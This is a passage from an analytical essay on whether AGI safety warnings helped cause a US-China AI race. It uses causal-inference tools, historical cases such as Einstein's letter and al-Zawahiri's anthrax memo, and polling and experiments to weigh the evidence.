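The estimated effect of a cause also depends on how we imagine removing it. Höfler gives the example of a heavy smoker who died of lung cancer at 54. If he had never smoked, he might have lived much longer, because his risk of heart disease would have been lower too. He would probably have gained less time if chemotherapy had saved him from the cancer, since his other risks would have remained. Likewise, the estimated influence of Aschenbrenner's essay depends on whether we imagine that he wrote nothing or that he wrote an equally popular essay calling for a treaty with China.

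### The probability that a cause was necessary

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an event would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur. For advocacy and a decision, it is

PN = P(no decision if the advocacy had been absent | both occurred)

In the example above, there is a 60% probability that the campaign was necessary for a program to exist by the end of 2027, but only a 20% probability that it was necessary for one to exist by the end of 2028. The delay is more informative because it does not require choosing a deadline.

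The probability of necessity can be very low even for a powerful cause. Suppose the advocacy and a startling new model would each have been enough on its own to produce a decision. If both occurred, removing only one would not have changed the decision, so the probability of necessity is zero for each.

The result is similar when the causes are less certain to work. Suppose the advocacy and the model each have an independent 90% chance of producing the decision, and nothing else can produce it. The chance that at least one works is 99%, and the chance that only the advocacy works is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If the decision happens, the probability that the advocacy was necessary is therefore 9 ÷ 99, or about 9%. The probability is the same for the model, but it is 100% for the two together. The advocates and the company that released the model could each truthfully say that the decision would almost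 certainly have happened without them. If the model had only a 50% chance of producing the decision, the probability that the advocacy was necessary would rise to 47%.

### Obstacles to showing that an idea mattered

ChatGPT may have increased both talk of AGI and government action, even if neither affected the other. It gave safety advocates a larger audience and gave officials their own reason to pay attention. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's R1 model likewise prompted new calls for deregulation in January 2025.

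Corporate rhetoric changed at the same time. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyzed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the executives' positions became more polarized, and they expressed more faith in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina declined to draw conclusions about how the texts affected readers.

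But a common cause does not rule out influence. An official who had never heard of AGI might have seen ChatGPT as just a better search engine. If so, both ChatGPT and the idea of AGI were necessary.

The advocate and the official may also have drawn on the same older sources. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He argued that the competitive advantage would be so compelling that a country that banned the technology would let someone else get it first. This argument, which makes up most of the case for racing, predates the safety community. Ray Kurzweil's popular books spread similar expectations, and DeepMind's Shane Legg credits one of them with forming his own.

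Films can spread worries about AI to people who haven't read safety research. In October 2023 Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that President Biden had found more to worry about in AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David, in which governments compete to control a rogue AI. Investors may also have had their own motives for talking about AGI. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined technology that people treat as a scientific prospect, and argues that venture capitalists keep promoting it because its promises attract money and are too distant to check. If so, they would have had reason to promote AGI whatever safety researchers wrote.

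People also choose jobs that suit the views they already hold. In an invented example from the discussion of staff networks, 6 of 10 officials linked to the safety community expected AGI within five years, compared with 1 of 10 unlinked officials. Tian and Pearl show that such counts can sometimes give the probability of necessity directly:

PN = 1 − 1 ÷ (rate among the linked ÷ rate among the unlinked)

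The ratio of the rates is 6, so PN is 83%. But the formula assumes that, without the network, the two groups would have been equally likely to expect AGI. If four of the six believers joined because they already expected AGI, the network was necessary for at most the other two, so PN is at most 33%. The formula also assumes that being in the network never causes anyone to stop expecting AGI.

Influence may also have run in the other direction. Some effective altruists suspect that colleagues became more hawkish after moving to Washington, where people lose standing if they argue that AI will be very powerful but that beating China to it is not urgent.

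Officials sometimes cite an idea or event after the decision it supposedly explains. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks later said R1 showed that "President Trump was right to rescind the Biden EO". R1 cannot have been the reason, because Trump had already vowed to repeal the order on his first day, as Responsible Statecraft reported before he took office. Most cases are harder to check than this one, and if Trump had made no such promise and had revoked the order a month later, Sacks's remark would look like good evidence that R1 caused the decision.

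Some causes are better hidden than others. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and safety researchers debate their own influence on public forums, so traces of both are easy to find. Intelligence reports and private lobbying are much harder to find. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Without that report, a researcher might have taken the videos for spontaneous public concern. Archives have since filled such gaps for some decisions about nuclear weapons and terrorism, but the archives on AI are mostly still closed.

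Finally, researchers tend to study the places where an idea caught on. In 2016, a White House committee summarized the idea of an intelligence explosion and set it aside. The idea also largely failed to catch on among Chinese policymakers, who care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world, as Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026. Anyone estimating how strongly the idea influences governments has to count these cases as well as the American commission that proposed an AGI Manhattan Project.

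### When a warning arrives as a prize

Ideas change as people repeat them. Someone who passes on Bostrom's point about world domination, but not his point about losing control, makes a warning about superintelligence sound like a reason to build it. This can happen without dishonesty, because briefings are short and often written for national security officials, whose job is to watch rivals.

Paul Triolo describes a change of this kind in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that the early focus, in 2021 and 2022, was on preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general. He says it then shifted to China, which might misuse AI or, if it reached AGI first, use it to gain "unspecified advantages". If Triolo is right that nobody specified the advantages, officials had kept Bostrom's conclusion about the leader but lost his explanation of how the lead would become decisive.

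The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims that AGI is near, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers free publicity and made governments covet the technology. His main example is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. But Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps" part of Hegseth's motive, and gives no evidence that Hegseth had heard it from safety advocates. AI companies were making similar claims about their products' power, and the more accurate those claims were, the less officials needed to hear them from safety advocates.

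Once an idea has changed in this way, it is hard to say whose influence led to the decision. Bostrom's book may have been necessary for a decision it did not recommend, but so may the person who left out the point about control. Classifying the people involved doesn't resolve this, because observers can classify the same person differently. In a forum discussion of the Jacobin article on chip controls, one participant called Eric Schmidt a longtermist, partly because he had warned about existential risk. Another said Schmidt seemed to see AGI as something like the nuclear bomb, a dangerous technology that America should develop before its competitors. The national security commission Schmidt chaired would be a channel for safety ideas under the first description and a fairly ordinary defense body under the second.

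Safety researchers and AI companies also overlap. The essay *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead "under the banner of safety". If so, some of these researchers influenced governments both by warning about AI and by making it more capable.

People who agree about the size of an effect can still disagree about whether it was good. Someone who thinks an American lead makes catastrophe less likely would welcome advocacy that brought chip controls forward by a year. Rendall and colleagues would worry more about anything that hastened a race. They argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each overestimate their own strength and go to war expecting to win.

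Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a warning persuaded five officials to support racing and five others to stop supporting it, the number in favor would stay the same even though ten officials had changed their minds.

### Three accounts of the race

In the 2023 Jacobin article, Jacob Davis argued that safety advocates drove the policy. He wrote that longtermists feared advanced AI in the hands of authoritarian regimes and spent years quietly pressing the White House to be more aggressive toward China. He acknowledged that many commentators credited ordinary protectionists and opponents of China instead. Some critics within effective altruism make a related charge. The forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* objects that most of the movement's money, power and influence supports racing to superintelligence "safely".

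The best evidence for this account is that two advocates of chip controls joined the government soon after testifying to Congress. Jason Matheny urged a House committee in September 2020 to adopt multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment, and joined the White House six months later. Saif Khan made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021, just before he joined the National Security Council staff. Even a forum critic who rejected most of the Jacobin article accepted that CSET had contributed heavily to the chip controls.

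US policy was already moving toward broad controls, which is the strongest evidence against the traced idea having caused them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a progression from restrictions on individual Chinese companies to the broad controls of 2022. If the government would have imposed the 2022 controls anyway, Matheny and Khan may only have brought them forward or changed their details.

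Transformer's 2026 investigation attributes much of the race to industry lobbying. It is based on an unpublished paper from April 2026, "When the Chips Are Down", by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They argue that technology companies used the story of a race with China to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and investment returns. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people telling this story believe it. It also attributes the Biden administration's chip policy partly to fear of AGI, so its account overlaps with Davis's.

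The lobbying account has some evidence that the argument persuaded its audience. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to American values and that several senators then took up the connection. Responsible Statecraft reports Marc Andreessen's claim that policymakers who favor regulation switch to "we need to beat the Chinese" when he brings up China. Andreessen has reason to exaggerate his persuasiveness, but few other sources describe policymakers changing their minds. His remark also suggests that his listeners already feared China.

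Companies were using the argument before most officials had heard of AGI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for his 2018 Senate testimony warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Lobbying explains the resistance to AI regulation better than it explains the chip controls. The controls are the biggest problem for this account because they cost powerful American companies sales. Nvidia called them "misguided", and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed strengthening them. Executives also disagreed among themselves. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who heads the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay restricted, but saw an opportunity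 in spreading American AI technology abroad.

On the third account, better AI and great-power rivalry would have been enough to start a race. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds that the cold war framing comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI, which has civilian and military uses, as key to national security and ideological competition. Rendall and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. This dilemma can arise without any influence from Bostrom's work.

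The best evidence for this account is that American officials keep arguing for an AI race without invoking AGI. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, telling a 2026 hearing that America needs "a decisive lead" because AI is already changing war, government and business. The Trump administration is also trying to win the race, even though several advisers have doubts about AGI.

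China is the strongest counterexample to the claim that rivalry and better models were enough to start a race to AGI. Its leaders face the same rivalry and saw the same models, but by Chan's account, Chinese policymakers have mostly pursued other goals. Chan attributes this partly to limited access to computing power and capital, so China may want to race but lack the means. If Chinese leaders still put adoption ahead of AGI once they have enough chips, the claim will be much harder to defend.

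## Historical cases in which archives showed what warnings did

Records on the atomic bomb have been open for decades, unlike most records on the AI race, and some of al-Qaeda's private files became public after 2001. In both cases, historians can check whether a warning about a weapon led anyone to build it.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. According to the Library of Congress's *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), he and two colleagues went to Albert Einstein, who knew the queen of Belgium, because they wanted to keep uranium from the Belgian Congo out of German hands. This led to a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, in which Einstein explained that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The Library writes that the letter "led to the Manhattan Project".

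Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who informally advised Roosevelt, discussed the letter with him on 11 October. Eight days later, Roosevelt told Einstein that he had set up a committee to study uranium. A researcher who stopped there would have almost all the evidence needed to support the hypothesis about AI: a named warning, proof that the president received it, his reply and a new government body.

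The committee did very little at first. Its chair, Lyman Briggs, was near retirement and felt no urgency, according to SHiPS's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, a set of teaching materials. He arranged $6,000 to buy graphite for experiments. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that in early 1940 the committee recommended limited funding for separating uranium isotopes and for Szilard and Enrico Fermi's work on chain reactions. By early 1941 American officials had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon.

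| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1939 | Columbia University physicists contact the US Navy | The Navy asks to be kept informed |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt receives Einstein's letter | A committee and $6,000 |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls write to the British government | The MAUD Committee |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible | Briggs does not share the report |
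| 9 October 1941 | Vannevar Bush takes the findings to Roosevelt | Faster research |
| Late 1942 | The program moves to production | A $400 million estimate and a final cost of $2 billion |

### The British calculation

In 1939, Niels Bohr said that separating enough uranium for a bomb would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory". Frisch and Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made of the rare isotope uranium-235 would need only about a pound of it. That figure was much too low, but they were right that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. They also warned that Germany might be working on one, and argued that the best reply would be the threat of a similar bomb.

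The British government set up the MAUD Committee to examine the idea of an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb could probably be ready by the end of 1943. When the Americans did not respond to its report, the physicist Mark Oliphant went to the United States to find out why, and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* records that Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October, before an American review of the British conclusions was finished. Roosevelt let Bush speed up the research and find out what a bomb would cost, but reserved the decision on production for himself.

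Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concluded in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that the outcome might not have been very different without Einstein's letter. He expects that another part of the government would have started a similar committee, and doubts that the bomb program needed one. The Navy contact supports his view, since it took place five months before the letter, according to Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. If Wellerstein is right, the bomb would have been ready at about the same time without the letter.

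In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Katja Grace that serious historians would not find his account very controversial, although his interpretation is stronger than usual. He also acknowledged that the committee may have kept some scientists working on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. That possibility deserves some weight because Fermi and Szilard's experiments led to the first reactor in December 1942. The Department of Energy takes a middle position, calling Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in 1939 "merely the first decision among many" that led to the Manhattan Project.

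MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes a study by Grace, who likewise found that the committee did not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Her support is only partly independent because Wellerstein was one of the people she interviewed.

Wellerstein found that the government inserted Einstein's letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report, although Smyth had given it half a sentence. Wellerstein suggests that officials were justifying themselves, since it was harder to criticize them for building the bomb if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary. The story also suited Einstein because it increased his standing. Sam Altman had a similar motive for crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky with speeding up AGI.

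Researchers can trace an idea's influence by finding out when the effort changed and then looking for what officials had just learned. Here the main change came 26 months after Einstein's letter, and a secret document prompted it. Frisch and Peierls had issued a warning too, so the case does not show that warnings have no effect. But they had also calculated that the weapon was feasible, and an ally's committee had checked the idea. Bush could act on a calculation and a committee's review more easily than on the possibility Einstein had raised.

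### When silence gives the secret away

Szilard had first tried to keep the Germans from learning about chain reactions by asking other physicists, in early 1939, not to publish on them. American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. He reported that splitting a uranium nucleus released 3.5 neutrons on average (the accepted figure is now about 2.5) and noted that a chain reaction seemed possible. According to MIRI, his paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programs.

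Even if it did, they might have started soon afterward without him. After the war the American physicist Ernest Lawrence argued from his own laboratory's work that Americans would have discovered fission "within a few weeks" if the Germans had kept it secret. Lawrence was arguing for open science, which gave him a reason to keep the estimate short. But several laboratories were doing similar experiments at the time, so a delay of years seems unlikely.

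Szilard's campaign produced a system for reviewing papers before publication, which the government later absorbed into its own secrecy rules. Research on fission gradually disappeared from Western journals, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed. Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across recent foreign journals, found nothing on nuclear topics, and concluded that the work had become secret because it was about weapons. He wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to resume research and build a bomb.

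Flerov was right, but the missing papers were weaker evidence than they look in hindsight. The war had also moved many physicists to radar and other projects, so fewer papers would have appeared even without a bomb program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding no papers was 90% if the West had a secret program and 30% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which would raise a 50% probability of a secret program to 75%. Someone who had not followed the field would not have known that any papers were missing.

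Soviet intelligence obtained the main findings of the MAUD report in the autumn of 1941, before Flerov wrote the letter that popular accounts often treat as the start of the Soviet bomb project. The government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge in early 1943. Even in Scientific Russia's admiring account, Flerov was recalled from the front in 1943 after intelligence confirmed that the West was working on a bomb.

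In an earlier Soviet warning, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, the physicist V. A. Maslov (1941) argued in February 1941 that a chain reaction was possible and that the country should organize work on military uses. He based his argument on research papers, most of them published abroad. No crash program followed. Soviet leaders may have found stolen British findings more convincing because nobody had meant them to see those findings, whereas Maslov and Flerov were scientists asking for support for their own field. The German invasion in June 1941 also changed the leaders' concerns, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of espionage.

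When the same news reaches a government by several routes, a researcher has to establish which arrived first and which officials relied on. Proving that Flerov's letter reached Stalin would not answer either question. The most useful records would be the papers officials had in front of them when they drafted the September 1942 order.

### A memo that names the warning

In November 2001, the night before Kabul fell to the Northern Alliance, a thief took two computers from an al-Qaeda office there. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter looking to replace a broken laptop, bought both for $1,100 (ArtsJournal, 2004). Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the desktop's main user. A US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used the machine (Taipei Times, 2002).

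The files included a message of 15 April 1999 from al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, about biological and chemical weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* quotes al-Zawahiri as writing that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he added, by worrying aloud again and again about how easy they were to make. The two men began a small program the following month.

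Al-Zawahiri's message comes about as close as a document can to recording an attention hazard. He was writing privately to a colleague, with no public reputation to protect, before anyone knew how the program would turn out. He admitted that his side had been slow to notice something its enemies already understood, and he named both the warning and the part of it that had interested him, the supposed ease of production.

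Al-Zawahiri's sentence is what process tracing calls a smoking gun, because few people would write it if no warning had reached them. Suppose the chance of finding such a sentence was 20% if enemy warnings had prompted the group's interest and 1% if they had not. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 20, which would raise the probability that warnings prompted the interest from 10% to 69%. But al-Zawahiri was also arguing for the program, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for having it. If that motive raised the 1% to 5%, the ratio would fall to 4 and the resulting probability to 31%.

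Other evidence makes it hard to take "only became aware" literally. Bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and al-Qaeda already had a committee on them in the early 1990s, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member, testified about alleged chemical weapons work in Sudan, in testimony reprinted by The New York Review of Books. *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons* (Sharaf-al-Din, 1999), published less than six weeks before the memo, reported that defendants in Egypt had confessed that men loyal to bin Laden already had germ weapons. The confessions are weak evidence, since the defendants made them to Egyptian investigators and nobody found the germs. Al-Zawahiri may have meant that the warnings made him take the weapons seriously, or he may have misremembered.

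The memo does not identify the warning either. One candidate is a television appearance in November 1997, when Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time of the memo, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both explanations could be partly right. The Tokyo attack also alarmed American officials, so it may have prompted both their warnings and al-Qaeda's interest.

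One memo also cannot show how much difference the warning made. Al-Qaeda might have noticed the Tokyo attack without help from American officials. The program's first budget was $2,000 to $4,000, and the scientist the group recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. The WMD Commission, which reviewed American intelligence, concluded in 2005 that the program was further along than analysts had believed, but the group never carried out an anthrax attack. The memo is strong evidence about what al-Zawahiri believed and fair evidence about a decision, but the effect on events was small. Groups that heard the same warnings and ignored them would have had little reason to write memos about them.

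### How AI differs

Only a few physicists could have explained an atomic bomb to Roosevelt in 1939, so historians can list most of the routes by which the idea might have reached him. Warnings about AGI are harder to trace because they have come from books, blogs, open letters, films and the companies building it. Even if an official credited "the warnings" in a private note, it would be unclear whose warnings they were, as it is with al-Zawahiri's phrase "the enemy".

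Companies also pay for most AI development. Historians could see how little Einstein's letter had achieved by following government money, because without that money there would have been no bomb. A researcher who followed only federal budgets for AGI would miss most of the spending and would also need company board papers. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI in its 2025 defense act, but the first two years of the Uranium Committee, formed in 1939, are a reason not to treat such a body as the start of a crash program.

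Nobody outside the program could see what an atomic bomb did until 1945, so officials had to rely on what scientists told them. Officials today have been able to try chatbots since 2022, so they are less likely to have needed a warning to notice AI. However, they cannot learn from using these products whether superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, and they still depend on experts and salespeople for that.

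Visible products also make silence harder to interpret. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models, an American analyst might reason as Flerov did and suspect a secret state program. But a lab can also stop publishing to protect its profits, an explanation Flerov did not have to consider.

No document about AI yet matches al-Zawahiri's memo. Altman's May 2015 email to Elon Musk comes closest, but he did not name a warning that had prompted it.

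## Experiments and comparisons that could isolate the effect

Even before internal files become public, researchers who study AI policy can learn something about an idea's effect by presenting it to some people and not to others, or by comparing groups that encountered it at different times.

If a lottery decides who receives a message, the people who receive it differ from the rest only by chance. In large groups, earlier beliefs, party loyalties and experience with chatbots balance out, and so do influences nobody thought to measure. The difference between the groups' average answers then estimates the message's effect, because any common cause affected both groups equally.

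Ordinary surveys lack this protection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how the organizers of a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 surveyed their audience before and after it. People who go to a talk about extinction are not typical, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether the arguments changed their views or they gave the answers they thought the hosts wanted. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that Americans who were more familiar with AI cared more about US leadership in AI. Familiarity may have made them care more, or people who already wanted the US to lead may have taken more interest in AI.

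### Six emails to state legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the closest real test on officials, which predates ChatGPT. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, randomly assigning each one to receive one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered factual information with a fact sheet. The control message only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Every message invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

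Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control message, and factual information did about as well. Among both Republicans and Democrats, messages about economic and geopolitical issues did no better than those about social and ethical ones. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond.

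The 30% is a relative increase, so its practical size depends on how many legislators responded to the control message. If 10% did, the stories drew responses from another 3 legislators per hundred. If only 1% did, the difference in equal groups of about 1,200 would be roughly 16 responses against 12.

Opening a link is evidence of exposure. A legislator may click on a story about China because the subject is alarming, because it seems exaggerated, or because an aide handles the inbox. The study did not measure votes, bills or stated opinions. The stories may also have been more inviting to click on than a think tank's home page.

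Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and "get it done". If that were true of state legislators in 2021, the geopolitical messages should probably have done better than the ethical ones. But state legislators have little to do with foreign policy, and the geopolitical messages also covered economics.

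Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested whether briefings change legislators' positions on real bills. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he explains that he briefed about 75 legislators while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly chose 4 for each legislator, for a total of about 300 briefings, or 19 per bill. He could then compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of colleagues who had not. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) used similar field experiments to study staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group deliberation.

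A randomized experiment with legislators would suit the hypothesis well, though nobody appears to have run one about AGI. Each legislator would receive one of four briefings at random: a neutral one, one on the power superintelligence might give a country, one on the danger of losing control of it, or one on both. If officials absorb the promise of power and discount the warning, those who hear both should favor racing to build superintelligence almost as much as those who hear only about power. The researchers would have to take the attention hazard seriously, because an effective briefing could leave some legislators keener to race.

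### Messages tested on the public

Survey experiments are much cheaper, and most of them use members of the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about existential risk, others saw five about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by a modest amount, 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses did not consistently drop, and it remained higher than concern about existential risk. The main article does not report whether the headlines changed support for any policy.

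Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose organizations want the public to demand regulation, looked for messages that would mobilize people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested several themes on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children performed best. This suggests that warnings about AGI are a weak way to win public support for regulation. Officials whose job is to think about national power might respond differently.

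Messages from outside the safety community can also change opinion. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI. Advocates of faster AI development evidently have arguments that don't mention AGI or China.

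An experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) comes closest to testing race rhetoric itself. It randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One quoted a national security official saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on the same risk with an appeal to common humanity. Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, by 27% according to GovAI.

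The article about staying ahead of China did not detectably increase support for racing, while one of the two warnings, the Musk article, reduced it. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the first result is hard to interpret. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the article about China may have added little. The second result also calls for caution because the Hawking article did not have the same effect.

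A much smaller experiment, reported in the forum post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, used a scenario in which China achieves an AI breakthrough. Forty-two readers of a LessWrong channel estimated the probability of four kinds of US-China cooperation, about half of them after imagining themselves as the American president during the crisis. With 21 people in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, about 0.9 standard deviations. The participants also already followed the safety community, and they predicted cooperation rather than saying whether they wanted it.

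The largest recent experiment randomized policies instead of messages. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first, though in China the preference for safety was not statistically significant. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but those in China and the United States did not. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favored safety less strongly than others did. They are only a rough proxy for officials, though a slightly closer one than the average citizen.

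The way a question presents a choice can affect answers as much as any message. In RAND's survey, 72% of Americans rated US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 in importance. But when Change Research made voters choose between leadership and safety in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. People can want the US to lead and still want safety more, so a study that asks only about leadership will overstate support for an AI race.

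Several surveys cover officials and specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveys 111 national security professionals, with questions about AGI and loss of control. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* uses answers from 129 state legislators. These surveys record opinions without randomly varying what people had heard. The effect of AGI messages on the officials who decide national strategy is still unmeasured.

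### Counting mentions before and after an event

An event study can stand in for an experiment by comparing how often something happened just before and just after a dated event, such as the 2023 extinction statement. A researcher could collect speeches, bills, hearings and strategy papers from several legislatures and governments, and calculate each week what share of the passages about AI mention AGI. Using a share keeps a general rise in talk about AI from looking like a rise in talk about AGI. The researcher would then extend the earlier trend past the event and measure how far the actual shares differed from it.

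| Event | Date | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | The US chip controls had come out in October |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March |
| "Situational Awareness" | June 2024 | SCSP had published its AGI paper in May |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | President Trump revoked Biden's AI order the same day |

The last row shows the difficulty most clearly. Imagine that mentions rise from 20 a month to 50 after January 2025. In monthly data, R1 and the change of administration begin at the same moment, so the researcher can estimate only their combined effect:

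effect of R1 + effect of the new administration = 30

R1could account for all 30, for none, or even for 40 if the new administration reduced mentions by 10. Every split fits the figures equally well, and more months of data wouldn't help. Daily data can separate events a week apart if people respond at once, as they may in speeches. But strategy papers take months to write, so one published in August 2023 could reflect ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the extinction statement all at once.

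*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT was released between the surveys, but the researchers write that they cannot rule out other influences. The officials' expectations of AI's effects, including the chance of a great-power war, did not change significantly, so greater fear of AI does not seem to explain the increased support for regulation.

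The second survey ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, and the extinction statement came out partway through, on 30 May. Comparing officials who answered before that date with those who answered afterwards would be a simple way to look for an effect of the statement separate from ChatGPT's, although late respondents may differ from early ones in other ways.

Distinctive vocabulary can help separate the effects of some events that happened too close together to distinguish by date. Aschenbrenner's essay popularized "unhobbling", his word for removing the limits that keep a model from using its abilities. A rise in the use of that word after June 2024 would be much stronger evidence of the essay's influence than a rise in the use of "AGI".

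Checking the steps between an event and a policy also helps. Trippenbach and colleagues found that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement, so any effect it had on officials probably did not come through mass public interest. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* tested whether the public's way of discussing AI predicted what federal policymakers said later. Policymakers' attention to AI in general followed the public's, but public attention influenced their attention to ethics only when the public was discussing economics. These results may simply reflect the public reacting faster than policymakers to the same news.

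### Offices with and without a fellow

Fellowship programs such as Horizon's offer another comparison, because some legislative offices host a fellow and others do not. A difference-in-differences study measures both groups before and after the fellows arrive:

effect = change in host offices − change in other offices

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all offices equally, such as a new model release. The table gives illustrative figures for the share of an office's AI statements that mention AGI.

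| Offices | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted a fellow | 4% | 14% | +10 points |
| Never asked for one | 2% | 6% | +4 points |
| Asked for one but got none | 4% | 13% | +9 points |

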